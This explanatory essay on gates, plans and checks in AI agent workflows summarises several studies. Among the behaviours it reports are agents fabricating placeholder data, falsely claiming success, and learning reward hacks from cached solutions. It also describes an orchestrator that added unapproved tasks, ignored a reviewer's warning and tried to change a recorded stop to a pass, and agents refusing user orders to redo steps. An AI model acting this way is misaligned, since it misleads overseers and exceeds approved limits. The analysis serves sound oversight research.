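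The gap is easiest to find before the work starts, by comparing the plan with an earlier statement of what the job requires. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied a way of running Claude Code that includes this comparison. The agent writes a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, and a reviewer checks each document against the one before. In the four projects with surviving reviews, the reviewer reported a blocking defect in the first version of 15 of the 20 documents. Eight times it reported that a specification left out something in the decision record, and three times that a plan had no step to meet one of the specification's criteria. Nobody confirmed that these were real defects. The method also can't find a requirement that none of the documents mentions, such as a duplicate check that the manager has in mind but never wrote down.

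*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent can do worse with a poor plan than with no plan. The study used SWE-agent, a harness for fixing bugs in existing software. Its standard plan tells the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. The researchers ran four models with this plan, with no plan and with six variations, for 21,120 runs in total. The standard plan helped, and removing a phase from it lowered success, even if the model usually ignored that phase. Even sensible additions could hurt when they came early in the plan and didn't match how the model normally worked.

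Agents in these runs could depart from the plan because it was only advice. GPT-5 mini adapted its approach to the difficulty of the bug and usually skipped writing a test to reproduce it. On a harder set of bugs, agents tended to give up on writing such tests and validated their patches with the project's existing ones. Gates between the phases would have prevented these departures, which would help when the agent was cutting corners but hurt when the plan was a bad fit. A gate can't distinguish between the two cases. Liu and colleagues found that agents followed the standard plan more closely on the bugs they fixed, but bugs that suit the plan may also be easier to fix.

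### The customer-service trial

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a fixed sequence. It uses 97 simulated banking tasks, such as disputing a transaction, raising a credit limit or closing an account. The bank's procedures are spread over 698 documents, which also contain the names of many of the tools the agent needs. A run succeeds only if the final database is correct and the agent made every required tool call.

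They compared three agents:

- The baseline had the benchmark's ordinary prompt and chose its own path.
- The skill-file agent also had three documents of written guidance on banking procedures, talking to customers and searching the bank's documents. It could depart from this guidance.
- The state-machine agent followed a sequence fixed in code: greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation. In each phase it received a short instruction and only the tools allowed in that phase.

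Each agent attempted each task once with every combination of five models and two retrieval settings. In one setting, the prompt contained the documents needed for the task, and in the other, the agent had to search for them. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed successfully.

| Model | Documents supplied: baseline | Skill files | State machine | Agent searches: baseline | Skill files | State machine |
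|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 52.7 | 49.5 | 38.8 | 14.7 | 18.9 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 46.2 | 48.4 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1 | 28.1 | 14.7 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 20.8 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 9.4 |

When the documents were supplied, the state machine significantly lowered success on four of the five models. When the agent had to search, the drop was significant only for DeepSeek v4 Pro, partly because the other models' baseline success rates were already low. Across all ten combinations of model and retrieval setting, there were 132 cases in which the baseline succeeded and the state machine failed, and 46 in which the reverse happened.

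The skill files made almost no difference overall, with 73 wins against the baseline and 71 losses. They did significantly better when the agent had to search than when it already had the documents. Lim and colleagues conclude that written procedures help by substituting for information the agent lacks, and add little when it has that information. The state machine also did better when the agent had to search, but it still lost more tasks than it won.

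The state machine's code sorts the customer's requests by keyword, and one rule puts anything about a credit limit before anything about a dispute. This order works when a customer wants a higher limit and also wants to file a new dispute, because the bank won't raise a limit while a dispute is pending. But if the dispute is already open, the agent has to resolve it before raising the limit, so the rule gives the wrong order. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

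The design may also have ended the execution phase too early. In that phase, the code removes one request from its queue after each successful tool call, and the phase ends when the queue is empty. A typical task needs eight changes to the bank's records, so if a customer made two requests, the phase could end after two calls with most of the changes still to make. Lim and colleagues didn't test whether this contributed to the failures, but they found that the state machine made individual changes less accurate in nine of the ten combinations. With Haiku and the documents supplied, the share of changes with the correct details fell from 51.5% to 16.7%.

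A bank might accept a lower success rate if the sequence reliably prevented serious breaches. Lim and colleagues measured one such breach, changing a record before verifying the customer's identity. With the documents supplied, Haiku's baseline did this in 41.7% of tasks. The state machine cut that to 11.7% and the skill files to 15.6%, though both also lowered Haiku's success rate. Most other baselines rarely broke the rule, and the state machine did not significantly improve on them. With DeepSeek v4 Flash and search, the state machine raised the breach rate from 2.1% to 9.5%.

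Such rates also depend on which model plays the customer. Qwen's baseline broke the verification rule in 32.0% of tasks with a weaker model in that role, compared with 10.4% with the one used in the main trial. A weaker simulated customer is worse at completing the identity check, so more conversations reach a change without verification.

### A rule on the phase or on the tool

The state machine was designed to prevent unverified changes but didn't. To find out why, Lim and colleagues added a single action precondition to the baseline agent. If the agent tried to change a record before verifying the customer's identity, the harness intercepted the call and returned an instruction to verify first. The agent could otherwise use any tool at any time.

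In a test with DeepSeek v4 Pro and the documents supplied, none of the agent's 467 changes came before verification when the precondition was in place. The state machine had allowed unauthorised changes in 4.4% of tasks, about the same as the baseline's 4.3%. With the precondition, the agent completed 49.0% of tasks, compared with 46.2% for the baseline and 20.0% for the state machine, though its lead over the baseline is small enough to be chance. The precondition cost about two and a half times as much per task as the baseline, because asking the agent to verify first made some conversations longer.

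The state machine failed because its gate depended on how the code classified the conversation's phase. When the code classified it as execution, it checked whether the agent had verified the customer and sent the agent back if not. But when it classified the phase as giving advice or confirming finished work, it skipped that check, and a change made then could go through. The precondition depends on the attempted action and whether verification has succeeded, regardless of the phase.

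The zero violations follow from how a precondition works. The more useful finding is that the agent still completed as many tasks. But the baseline had broken the rule in only four tasks with this model, so the precondition had little to correct. Lim and colleagues didn't try it with Haiku, which broke the rule far more often and might have struggled more after a refusal. Moving the rule also may not account for the whole difference in success, because the state machine restricted the agent's tools and added instructions in every phase.

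The result also doesn't count against gated sequences like StateGate's, where the orchestrator moves to the next stage only after checking files and so doesn't have to guess the stage from a conversation. But the trial is a good reason to use preconditions for rules that must hold whatever order the work is done in. For example, a bank's agent can handle a dispute before or after an account closure, as long as it verifies the customer before changing anything.

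### Blocked, cancelled and repeated steps

Lim and colleagues' customers made their requests under a fixed procedure, but in the procurement test by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, the procedure changed midway. When the user cancelled a step, the prerequisites of some other steps changed too. The user later asked about the cancelled step.

The table shows how often Qwen3-235B carried out a step when it shouldn't have. In these runs, the model did not reason before each turn and the instructions did not say that each step should happen only once.

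| The user's message | Conversation only | Accurate checklist | One-line directive | Directive and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings up a finished step again | 43% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Asks about a cancelled step | 28% | 24% | 9% | 0% |
| Asks for a blocked step | 11% | 4% | 5% | 0% |

The checklist helped a lot with finished steps but hardly at all with cancelled ones, and only the gate stopped all three kinds of mistake.

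Zhang and colleagues replayed moments when the user brought up a finished step, to see why the agent repeated it. In most cases, the agent confirmed that the step's prerequisites were complete, then carried out the step without mentioning that it was already done. The agent relied mainly on its own earlier reply to tell what it had finished. When the researchers erased that reply from the conversation, the rate of repetition rose from 21% to 79%. A harness that summarises old text could therefore cause the agent to repeat work if the summary omits its replies about finished steps.

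A stronger model may need less constraint. DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning before each turn, succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes without being told that each step should happen only once. When the instructions included one sentence stating this rule, the model succeeded in all 32, with only the conversation to work from. Without reasoning, adding the rule raised its successes from 4 to 11. These samples are small, but they suggest that some apparent tracking failures come from unclear instructions.

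Showing the agent the record can also cause the opposite mistake. When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each turn, it refused 5% of the user's orders to redo a step if it saw only the conversation, and 20% if it also saw the checklist. The agent seems to have treated "done" as final. A plan therefore needs a way to reopen a step that has been marked finished.

### When the gate causes the omission

The gate's record can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had the agent's model build the record from the user's instructions and update it when the plan changed. Across ten sets of gated runs with Qwen3-235B, the agent failed to carry out an available step 68 times. In 35 of these cases, the gate caused the skip by wrongly marking the step as blocked, which the agent could not override.

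Misunderstood requests had the same effect. In the main test, the user's requests closely followed the wording of the plan. Zhang and colleagues had another model rephrase them, so that "place the main equipment order" became "the major equipment acquisition". The program that matched requests to steps sometimes matched a rephrased request to a neighbouring step, and told the agent that the work was already done or blocked. The agent acted on this and skipped a step it still had to do. Over 64 episodes, the gated agent's success rate fell from 100% to 78%, while the agent with only the conversation understood the rephrased requests and did no worse.

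A refusal can also lead the agent to tell the user that it completed an action when it didn't. In the original design, the agent learned of a refused action only on the next turn, after it had replied to the user. With the smaller Qwen model, 70 of 86 replies containing a refused action read as though the work had been done. When the gate returned the refusal in the same turn, so that the agent could correct its reply, none of the 89 replies read that way. Gates on actions should therefore return refusals before the agent answers the user.

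### Letting the agent change the plan

The usual response to all four kinds of misfit is replanning, in which the agent or a separate planner revises the remaining steps when something unexpected happens. The revised plan can add the missing duplicate check, move the emails forward, drop a request for a receipt that has arrived or reopen a claim. Greenblatt's outer planner did a limited form of this by creating new tasks for work that a reviewer had found missing.

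But an agent that can rewrite the plan can also remove a step from it, and the gates will then pass without that step. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to avoid work. It might merge two steps and lose a detail, or decide that a tedious check is no longer relevant. The result is the same as if the planner had left the step out from the start, except that an earlier version of the plan included it.

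No one seems to have directly measured how often agents drop required steps this way, but Zhang and colleagues tested a related skill, updating the plan accurately. The models recorded the original dependencies and the cancelled step correctly at least 99.5% of the time. When the user replaced a step's prerequisites, accuracy ranged from 81% to 98%. The smaller Qwen model correctly recorded the removal of a prerequisite only 68% of the time, and a missed removal could leave a step waiting for something it no longer needed. That error rarely did harm in the test, where the gated agent still succeeded in 97% to 99% of episodes, but it shows that a model can read a plan almost perfectly and still make mistakes when revising it.

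Abdo and Brom's audit of their own work shows how plans change when nobody has set rules for changing them. They ran nine jobs in seven projects, including software, books and the paper itself. In the projects whose transcripts survive, they mostly used Claude Opus 5. The user had to approve the task list before work began. An orchestrator, here a model rather than a program, then gave each task to a separate agent, along with a list of the files that agent could change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compared the project's files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found an undeclared change.

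The workflow had no rule for changing the task list during the work. Some orchestrators improvised one, adding numbered amendments that the user approved. At other times, the user asked for something and the orchestrator did it outside any task. The file check recorded some of these changes as undeclared and others as normal. At least three times, the orchestrator took a new inventory that included changes made outside the tasks, so later checks could not detect them.

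In one book project, the orchestrator asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The reply was to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator took this as permission and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewer warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the orchestrator edited them and sent them out within two minutes, without asking the user or requesting another review. The user later objected and told it to undo the change. When the file check flagged the reversal, the orchestrator recorded a stop, then tried to change the record to a pass and continued.

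The file checks were a poor defence against changes of plan. The orchestrator flagged 11 of 247 checks and stopped the work four times, but never because the task list had changed. Cloud-sync software caused three of the stops, and an extra syntax check by a working agent caused the other. Abdo and Brom studied only their own projects and didn't compare them with any that lacked the controls, so the counts don't show how often such problems occur elsewhere. The book project does show that a user's approval doesn't fix a plan if the model carrying it out can still edit the task list.

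A developer can allow replanning without letting steps disappear by keeping the requirements separate from the plan. The agent can change the plan but not the requirements. Whenever it proposes a new plan, code checks that each requirement has been met, has a step that will meet it, or has an approved cancellation. For the expense claims, the agent could split the policy check in two or move it after the emails, but it couldn't drop the check without approval. A step can still keep its name while covering less work, so the gate at the end of the step has to test the work.

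### Who should approve changes?

The agent doing the work should be able to propose any change, but it shouldn't approve the removal of a required step. Whoever is responsible for the requirement should decide that, and this isn't always the user. A bank customer can withdraw a request for a higher credit limit but can't waive the bank's identity check. The finance manager may be able to drop the search for duplicate claims, but an employee whose claim is under review should not be able to.

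Adding a step can also need approval, depending on what the step can change and whether anyone can undo it. An extra search for duplicates does little harm, but the four tasks added to the book project replaced figures that its authors wanted to keep.

Abdo and Brom suggest turning a request made during the work into an amendment task, which is added to the file check once the user approves it. They also suggest having the software, rather than the model, require this approval. They haven't tested either idea, but the figures case supports both. The reviewer found the problem in time, but its warning had no effect because the orchestrator could ignore it. The user's vague reply would also have been harder to mistake for consent if the software had shown the four proposed tasks and asked for a yes or no.

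People will stop reading approval requests if there are too many. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, after cloud synchronisation had triggered a stop, they told the agent to continue without asking at each step. Code can reduce the number of requests by approving changes that follow rules set in advance. If a receipt for C17 arrives, the harness can mark the email for C17 as unnecessary and record the receipt as evidence. It can also accept any reordering of the steps that respects their prerequisites.

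## How do errors get through the gates?

Even a sequence that fits the job lets some mistakes through. Suppose the extraction agent records the amount on C12 as $84 instead of $48. The policy agent compares the wrong amount with the limit on meals, and the figure in its verdict does appear in the record. The report's total matches the extracted amounts. All four gates pass, and the finance manager gets a wrong report. A gate reduces the number of mistakes that reach the next stage, but by how much depends on how often the gate itself is wrong.

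### How much an imperfect gate helps

Suppose an agent's attempt at a stage is good with probability *p*. The gate rejects good work with probability *a* and accepts bad work with probability *b*, and the agent tries again until an attempt passes. Good work gets through at a rate of *p*(1−*a*) per attempt and bad work at a rate of (1−*p*)*b*, so the chance that the accepted work is good is

*p*(1−*a*) / (*p*(1−*a*) + (1−*p*)*b*)

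The table applies this to ten independent stages. Each gate rejects 5% of good work, and *p* is 0.95 at every stage except the hard one, where it is 0.3.

| Set-up | Chance that all ten stages are good |
|---|---|
| No gates | 60% |
| Gates that accept 20% of bad work | 90% |
| Gates that accept 80% of bad work | 65% |
| One hard stage, no gates | 19% |
| One hard stage, gates that accept 20% of bad work | 61% |

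Equivalently, the formula means that a gate multiplies the odds of good work by (1−*a*)/*b*. At an ordinary stage, this raises the odds from 19:1 to about 90:1 when *b* is 0.2, but only to about 23:1 when *b* is 0.8. If a gate accepts bad work as readily as good work, it doesn't improve the odds, however often it sends the agent back.

At the hard stage, the gate raises the chance of good work from 30% to 67%, but the stage still accounts for most of the remaining risk. Adding a second gate there, with the same error rates and mistakes unrelated to the first gate's, raises the overall chance of good work from 61% to 82%. Adding a second gate to each of the nine easy stages instead raises it only to 66%.

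Real harnesses limit retries. With three attempts per stage, the run with one hard stage finishes with everything good 49% of the time, finishes with a hidden mistake 32% of the time, and stops before finishing the other 19%. The limit turns some runs that would otherwise have finished, both good and bad, into visible failures, but it does not make the accepted work any better.

### Retries favour whatever the gate accepts

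An agent reading a blurred receipt might get the amount right on 30% of attempts, misread it on 14% and leave the field blank on 56%. A gate that requires an amount rejects the blanks and accepts everything else. After enough retries, the share of correct amounts rises to 68%, but the share of misread amounts also more than doubles, to 32%, and no blank fields remain to show that the agent had trouble reading the receipt.

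Feedback from the gate can strengthen this effect. StateGate adds a list of missing items to the prompt before each retry, which should help the agent fill in a blank field. But the list cannot include a wrong amount that the gate did not detect, so retries improve the work most in the areas the gate checks.

The formula also assumes that retries are independent, but some mistakes recur every time. In BABA-Bench, agents that missed a permission in one attempt usually missed it again in another. In the extreme case, each stage has a 5% chance of presenting a problem that the agent always gets wrong, and the agent always gets everything else right. Retrying then never fixes bad work, so the chance that all ten stages are good stays at 60% with any gate.

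Suppose a reviewer judges each attempt afresh, with the same 5% and 20% error rates, and the agent has three attempts. The gates stop 23% of runs and let 17% finish with a hidden mistake. With unlimited attempts, any mistake the agent kept repeating would eventually pass. Gates help with recurring mistakes by stopping the run, so a high retry limit makes them less effective.

### When the worker and the checker share a blind spot

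The value of *b* depends on which mistakes the worker makes. If the worker and the reviewer are instances of the same model, both may misread the same clause of the expenses policy. A developer might test the reviewer on randomly planted mistakes, find that it misses 20% of them, and expect a ten-stage figure of 90%. If the reviewer misses 80% of the mistakes that this worker tends to make, the figure is actually 65%. A second reviewer that uses the same model may not help much.

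In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI reviewers misjudge agents' work. They collected 2,518 records of agents working on software, computer use and biological data analysis, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each faulty run. Six models read a selection of the records and judged whether each contained a mistake. On 600 software runs, GPT-5.5 missed 18% of the faulty runs, and its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 68% of the faulty runs but wrongly flagged only about 17% of the correct ones.

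With these rates in the formula, gates run by GPT-5.5 would raise the ten-stage figure from 60% to 81%, but each stage would take about 2.3 attempts. Gates run by Opus 4.6 would raise it to 65%. These results are only illustrative, because the models were judging whole runs, which averaged 28 steps. Checking one short sub-task is easier, and newer models may judge better.

Training a model specifically to review work may help more than using a larger one. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a four-billion-parameter model, on records with labelled mistakes, then used it to choose the best of several attempts at each job in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those chosen by the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.8% for single attempts by Opus 4.6. Choosing the best attempt is easier than deciding whether one attempt is good enough,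 so these figures do not show how well Scout would work as a gate.

An artefact check does not inherit the worker's misreadings, because code that adds up 40 amounts does not interpret the policy. But it can miss errors that its developer overlooked or misunderstood. If the developer and the worker both take "per head" to mean "per receipt", the check will pass incorrect work.

### Does gating make context length irrelevant?

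Huang and colleagues' proof that gating makes compliance independent of context length depends on how they define compliance. A run complies if the required checks are "judged satisfied" at the end of each stage, so a broken gate that accepts everything would produce perfect compliance. The proof compares how often an agent follows an instruction with how often a checker works, which are different quantities. It also uses one figure, δ, for the chance of either kind of wrong judgement, although the two kinds have opposite effects. Rejecting good work delays the job, while accepting bad work lets a mistake through and raises measured compliance.

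The claim is true in a narrower sense, because code that counts records gives the same result on the same files whether the agent's context holds 5,000 tokens or 500,000. But the agent still has to produce the files, and the researchers themselves assume it becomes less likely to follow the stage's instructions as its context grows. StateGate reduces this risk by starting each stage with a short prompt. That protection comes from dividing the work, and it weakens if a single stage involves reading hundreds of files.

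Rules that code cannot check limit compliance further. Huang and colleagues calculate overall compliance by multiplying compliance with the checked rules by compliance with those left in the prompt. If four rules stay in the prompt and the agent follows each 95% of the time, overall compliance cannot exceed 81%, even with perfect gates. By their assumption, this ceiling falls as the context grows. Their formula therefore contradicts their conclusion that leaving rules in the prompt, which they call "graceful degradation", makes it longer without compromising fidelity.

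Gating does not improve the model's reasoning. A gate can make an agent open the source code and write an analysis, but if the agent understands the code poorly, it may still reach the wrong conclusion.

### A million steps without a mistake

Errors need not accumulate if the check at each step is good enough. One example is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, from November 2025. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

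Each model call made one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. At each step, the system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the researchers had found that such answers were more likely to be wrong.

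If the right answer has probability *p* on each vote and all the wrong answers agree, the chance that the right one wins by a margin of *k* is

1 / (1 + ((1−*p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, made about one mistake in a thousand steps when its answers were of normal length. Without voting, it would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. With a margin of three, the formula gives about one wrong decision in a billion steps and a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake, which the system did.

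Three votes per step meant at least 3.1 million model calls. The researchers chose a small model without extended reasoning because it was accurate enough, and say this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. In their analysis, the number of calls grows slightly faster than the number of steps. The cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because two votes match only if every step in them matches.

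Voting makes the most common answer more likely to win, even if it is wrong. At the hard stage in the table, where *p* is 0.3, a gate raised the chance of good work to 67%. Voting with a margin of three would lower it to 7% if the wrong answers agreed. The puzzle came closest to this at step 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle. In the published examples of wrong answers at that step, the model read one stack from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. The right answer still won, but separate calls can evidently make the same mistake.

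The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers knew in advance how to divide it, and each step had one right answer that depended only on the strategy and a short description of the disks. They could compare votes by exact match and measure the model's error rate beforehand because they knew every correct move. Ordinary code can also solve the puzzle, but the purpose was to test whether models could carry out a long procedure.

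Few jobs share all these features. Several agents could vote on the amount printed on C12, but they might give different and equally defensible reasons for classing a dinner as client entertainment. Voting on the amounts would not reveal that the plan lacked a check for duplicates. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers had agents write and vote on the decomposition as well. The system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy, but multiplication also has a known answer and a natural way to divide it into steps.

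### A check passes but the next step is still wrong

An agent can complete a step correctly and then ignore what it found. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 simulated industrial projects. The benchmark is named after Define, Measure, Analyze, Improve and Control, a sequence that manufacturers follow to improve quality. Some results rule out the next analysis. For instance, if a measuring instrument is unreliable, the agent should not use the instrument's readings to judge the product. It may need to stop or do a different analysis.

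The benchmark includes pairs of projects that reach the same decision with different data, so that continuing is right in one and wrong in the other. Across 13 models, agents chose correctly on 92% of these paired decisions when the data allowed them to continue, but on only 19% when it did not.

In one project, GPT-6 Astra had to assess a factory's reject rate, which depended on inspectors judging circuit boards by eye. It first measured how well the inspectors agreed with a set of known answers. The score was 0.46, below the required 0.60. After the factory rewrote the inspection criteria, a second study gave 0.55. The agent should have reported that the inspections were unreliable and stopped. Instead, it ran four more analyses, including one comparing the reject rates of two machines.

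The benchmark has an "integrity gate" that sets an agent's score to zero if it accesses data the environment has withheld. Peng and colleagues found no unauthorised access in any reported run, including all 1,261 first attempts. The gate tested only access to data, so agents could pass it and still use permitted data for analyses that their own results had ruled out.

The agent made 548 wrong decisions in cases where it should not have continued. In 201 of them, it reported the diagnostic result correctly but then ignored it. In 174 of these 201, the failed diagnostic appears in the record before the forbidden analysis. Most of the other errors involved a wrong, missing or unreported diagnostic.

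The 19% figure also makes the agents look worse than their reports do, because the benchmark counts a decision as wrong if the agent runs a forbidden analysis, even if it leaves the result out of its report. Experts who reviewed a sample estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of cases where the agent should have stopped (95% confidence interval 31% to 61%).

A gate therefore has to check both that the agent did the work and that the result allows the next stage to start. An agent that marks 25 of the 40 expense claims as illegible may have finished extracting them, but the company shouldn't want a normal report based on the other 15. The extraction gate needs a limit on illegible claims and a different route for jobs that exceed it.

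Code could have enforced only some of the benchmark's rules. A harness can withhold data until a diagnostic passes, but not if the diagnostic needs the same data as the forbidden analysis. In that case, an agent that can write its own programs can run the analysis anyway, though a later gate could still keep the result out of the report. In the benchmark, only nine of the 31 projects that should have ended early had a lock on the forbidden route, and the lock relied on the agent's own statement that the diagnostic had passed. The results therefore do not show how agents would behave behind gates that check whether the diagnostic passed.

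Telling agents that they may stop helped some of them, but it also made some stop when they should have continued. Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on cases where it should not continue, but fell from 82% to 67% on cases where it should. Twelve of the 13 models still got fewer than half of the should-not-continue cases right. In a smaller test, stating the rules directly raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on those cases to 44% with almost no loss elsewhere, but lowered Astra's accuracy on cases where it should continue by 42 percentage points. Tests of a stopping rule should therefore include cases where stopping would be wrong.

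### Why late discovery is costly

A hidden mistake in one stage can spoil every later stage that depends on it. In a ten-stage task where each stage uses the one before, the agent has to repeat only one stage if the gate catches a mistake in stage 2 immediately, but eight if nobody notices until stage 9. Some of that work may be impossible to undo, such as emails the agent has already sent. Small errors that each gate tolerates can also add up, as in the toy task with a target of 100.

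Agents rarely notice and correct their own mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. When a mistake caused no visible failure, they caught it in about one run in seven. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference may arise because difficult tasks produce many mistakes close together, but it is also consistent with agents building on their own errors.

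Outside feedback appears to matter more for completing a task than whether the agent notices its own mistakes. In software tasks, agents failed to notice 76% of their first mistakes but still completed the task 72% of the time, because failed tests and error messages exposed many problems. In computer use, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but completed only 19% of tasks, because they had less feedback to help them fix it. Rahman and colleagues describe the findings on recovery and the differences between fields as directional because some samples are small.

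A check on the last step alone would miss most of these failures, because the final step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs. Finding the source of a failure by reading back through the record is also hard. The best model identified the exact first mistake in 26.8% of faulty software runs and 32.3% of faulty computer-use runs. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake as correct raised the best results to 48.7% and 54.2%. About 43% of the failed runs had no single first mistake, because the failure built up gradually.

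Gates can make a mistake easier to trace because each stage ends with a saved set of files. If the report's total is wrong, the harness can compare it with the verdicts, then the extracted records, then the original receipts, until it finds where they disagree. Knowing which stages are weak also helps. In the ten-stage example with one hard stage, that stage contains a mistake in 84% of the runs that finish with a hidden mistake, so it is the best place to look first.

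### When to return to an earlier stage

When a stage fails its gate, StateGate repeats that stage. This works if the mistake happened there. But if the report's total is wrong because the extraction agent misread C12, rewriting the report cannot fix it. The reporting agent will either use up its retries, which stops the job, or find a way to pass the gate while leaving C12 wrong.

The harness should return to an earlier stage when there is evidence that its output is wrong, such as a mismatch between the amount on C12's receipt and the amount in its record. Repeated failures of the same kind despite specific feedback also suggest a problem in an earlier stage. A single vague complaint from a reviewer is weaker evidence. GPT-5.5's record on the software runs shows how often a reviewer can flag correct work, and each unnecessary return repeats good work and may damage it. Trying the current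 stage once more, or getting a second opinion from a different kind of check, usually takes less work than going back.

Agents can go back and fix an error without repeating the whole job. If the extraction agent mistook a photographed menu for C17's receipt, the agents have to correct C17's record, repeat its six policy verdicts, request the real receipt and update the report. The other 39 claims can stay as they are if the harness has recorded which outputs depend on C17. The harness must also cancel the gate passes that relied on the old record. StateGate's ordinary loop skips gates that have already passed, which saves time after a crash but would leave C17's old verdicts in place after a correction.

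The best time to recheck earlier work is just before an action that can't be undone. Before the agent emails employees about missing receipts, the harness could have a different model reread a sample of the original claims, including some marked "receipt attached". Correcting a mistake at that point means redoing a few records, but after the emails have gone out, the company may also have to apologise to employees.

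## Can an agent pass a gate without doing the work?

The agent that recorded C12 as $84 had at least read the receipt. Suppose instead that it opens all 40 claims, as the tool log requires, but fills in the last 15 records with made-up names and amounts. Every record is complete, so the agent passes the extraction gate without extracting anything from those 15 claims.

### Meeting the check but not its purpose

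If a gate relies on the agent's own report, as Greenblatt's stop hook did, the agent can pass it by falsely claiming to have finished. An agent can also pass by truthfully listing the missing steps as "future work", if a reviewer accepts that. And it can satisfy a count with output that nobody uses, like most of the 25,232 files that one agent produced in the StateGate comparison.

An agent can submit placeholder results in place of work it didn't or couldn't do. *Tmax* (2026) describes a small model trained to work from a command line. Its task was to extract invoice data from a set of documents, but it accidentally deleted them, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the invoice table by hand. It wrote in its reasoning that the evaluation probably checked the final state. That attempt scored zero, but in one run that Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent fabricated a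 result instead of computing it, and the benchmark scored the task as solved.

A convincing write-up can also persuade a reviewer that the work is finished, especially if the write-up is most of what the reviewer reads.

A gate that handles disclosed gaps badly can easily end up favouring agents that keep quiet about the work they skipped. In OverclaimBench, Grok 4.6 left files unopened in 82 of its 100 reviews. Smyth and colleagues report that it admitted this in 20, falsely claimed a complete review in 8 and said nothing about the gap in 54. A gate that checked only for false claims would catch just those 8. One that rejected any report mentioning a gap would send back the 20 honest reports and pass the other 62 incomplete ones. A check of the tool log would reject all 82, whatever the agent wrote.

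### Inability, habit or reward?

All of this can happen without a plan to deceive, because an agent may not know that it has failed. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that agents often never acknowledge their first mistake. The error can also come from another agent. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

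Inability doesn't explain the *Tmax* case well, since the model wrote that the original files were gone and that it couldn't complete the task perfectly without them. In another run, the same model called its own solution cheating and submitted it anyway. A light check of the runs found only these two clear cases, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

Agents may also claim success out of habit, because reports of finished work usually end that way. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that in customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had. This looks like a habit, though one that training may have created.

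A third possibility is that training rewarded passing the check. *Maco-RL* (2026) found direct evidence for this while training agents to write code. Some environments contained a copy of the solution, for example in a package cache, and models learned to find and use it. In one early run, models did this in 12% of attempts on one group of tasks, but these attempts made up 43% of those that earned a reward. Training was therefore reinforcing the shortcut as well as the real work.

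A model can learn from such rewards without thinking about them. In the LessWrong discussion of the Redwood Research report, one contributor doubts that current AIs actively model the training process and choose actions to score well in it. In the Alignment Forum discussion *There are two distinct safety problems with handing off alignment research*, a commenter replies that the behaviour is well explained by AIs doing what training would have rewarded. Both are opinions, not experimental results, and they are compatible because training can reinforce a behaviour whatever the model's reasons for it. The *Tmax* model did reason about its evaluation, but one example can't show that this is typical.

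### How often failed agents report success

Advani calls it a "false success" when an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. The definition covers only failed tasks, so it excludes an agent that skips a step and still reaches the right result.

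The study used two collections of existing records. The first contained 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark, by eight families of models, and 1,730 of these runs failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message and found that 36% were false successes, 44% were honest failures and 20% were ambiguous. A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

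False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. An agent may be less likely to claim success when someone else can see the result. But telecom was the only domain with this feature, so Advani could not rule out that other differences between the tasks explained the gap.

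The second collection came from AppWorld, where agents write code to complete tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and shopping. An agent reports its outcome by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani did not need to interpret its wording. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the result, and also excluded runs that ended without a report. Of the remaining 1,879 failures, the agents had reported 1,425 (75.8%) as successes.

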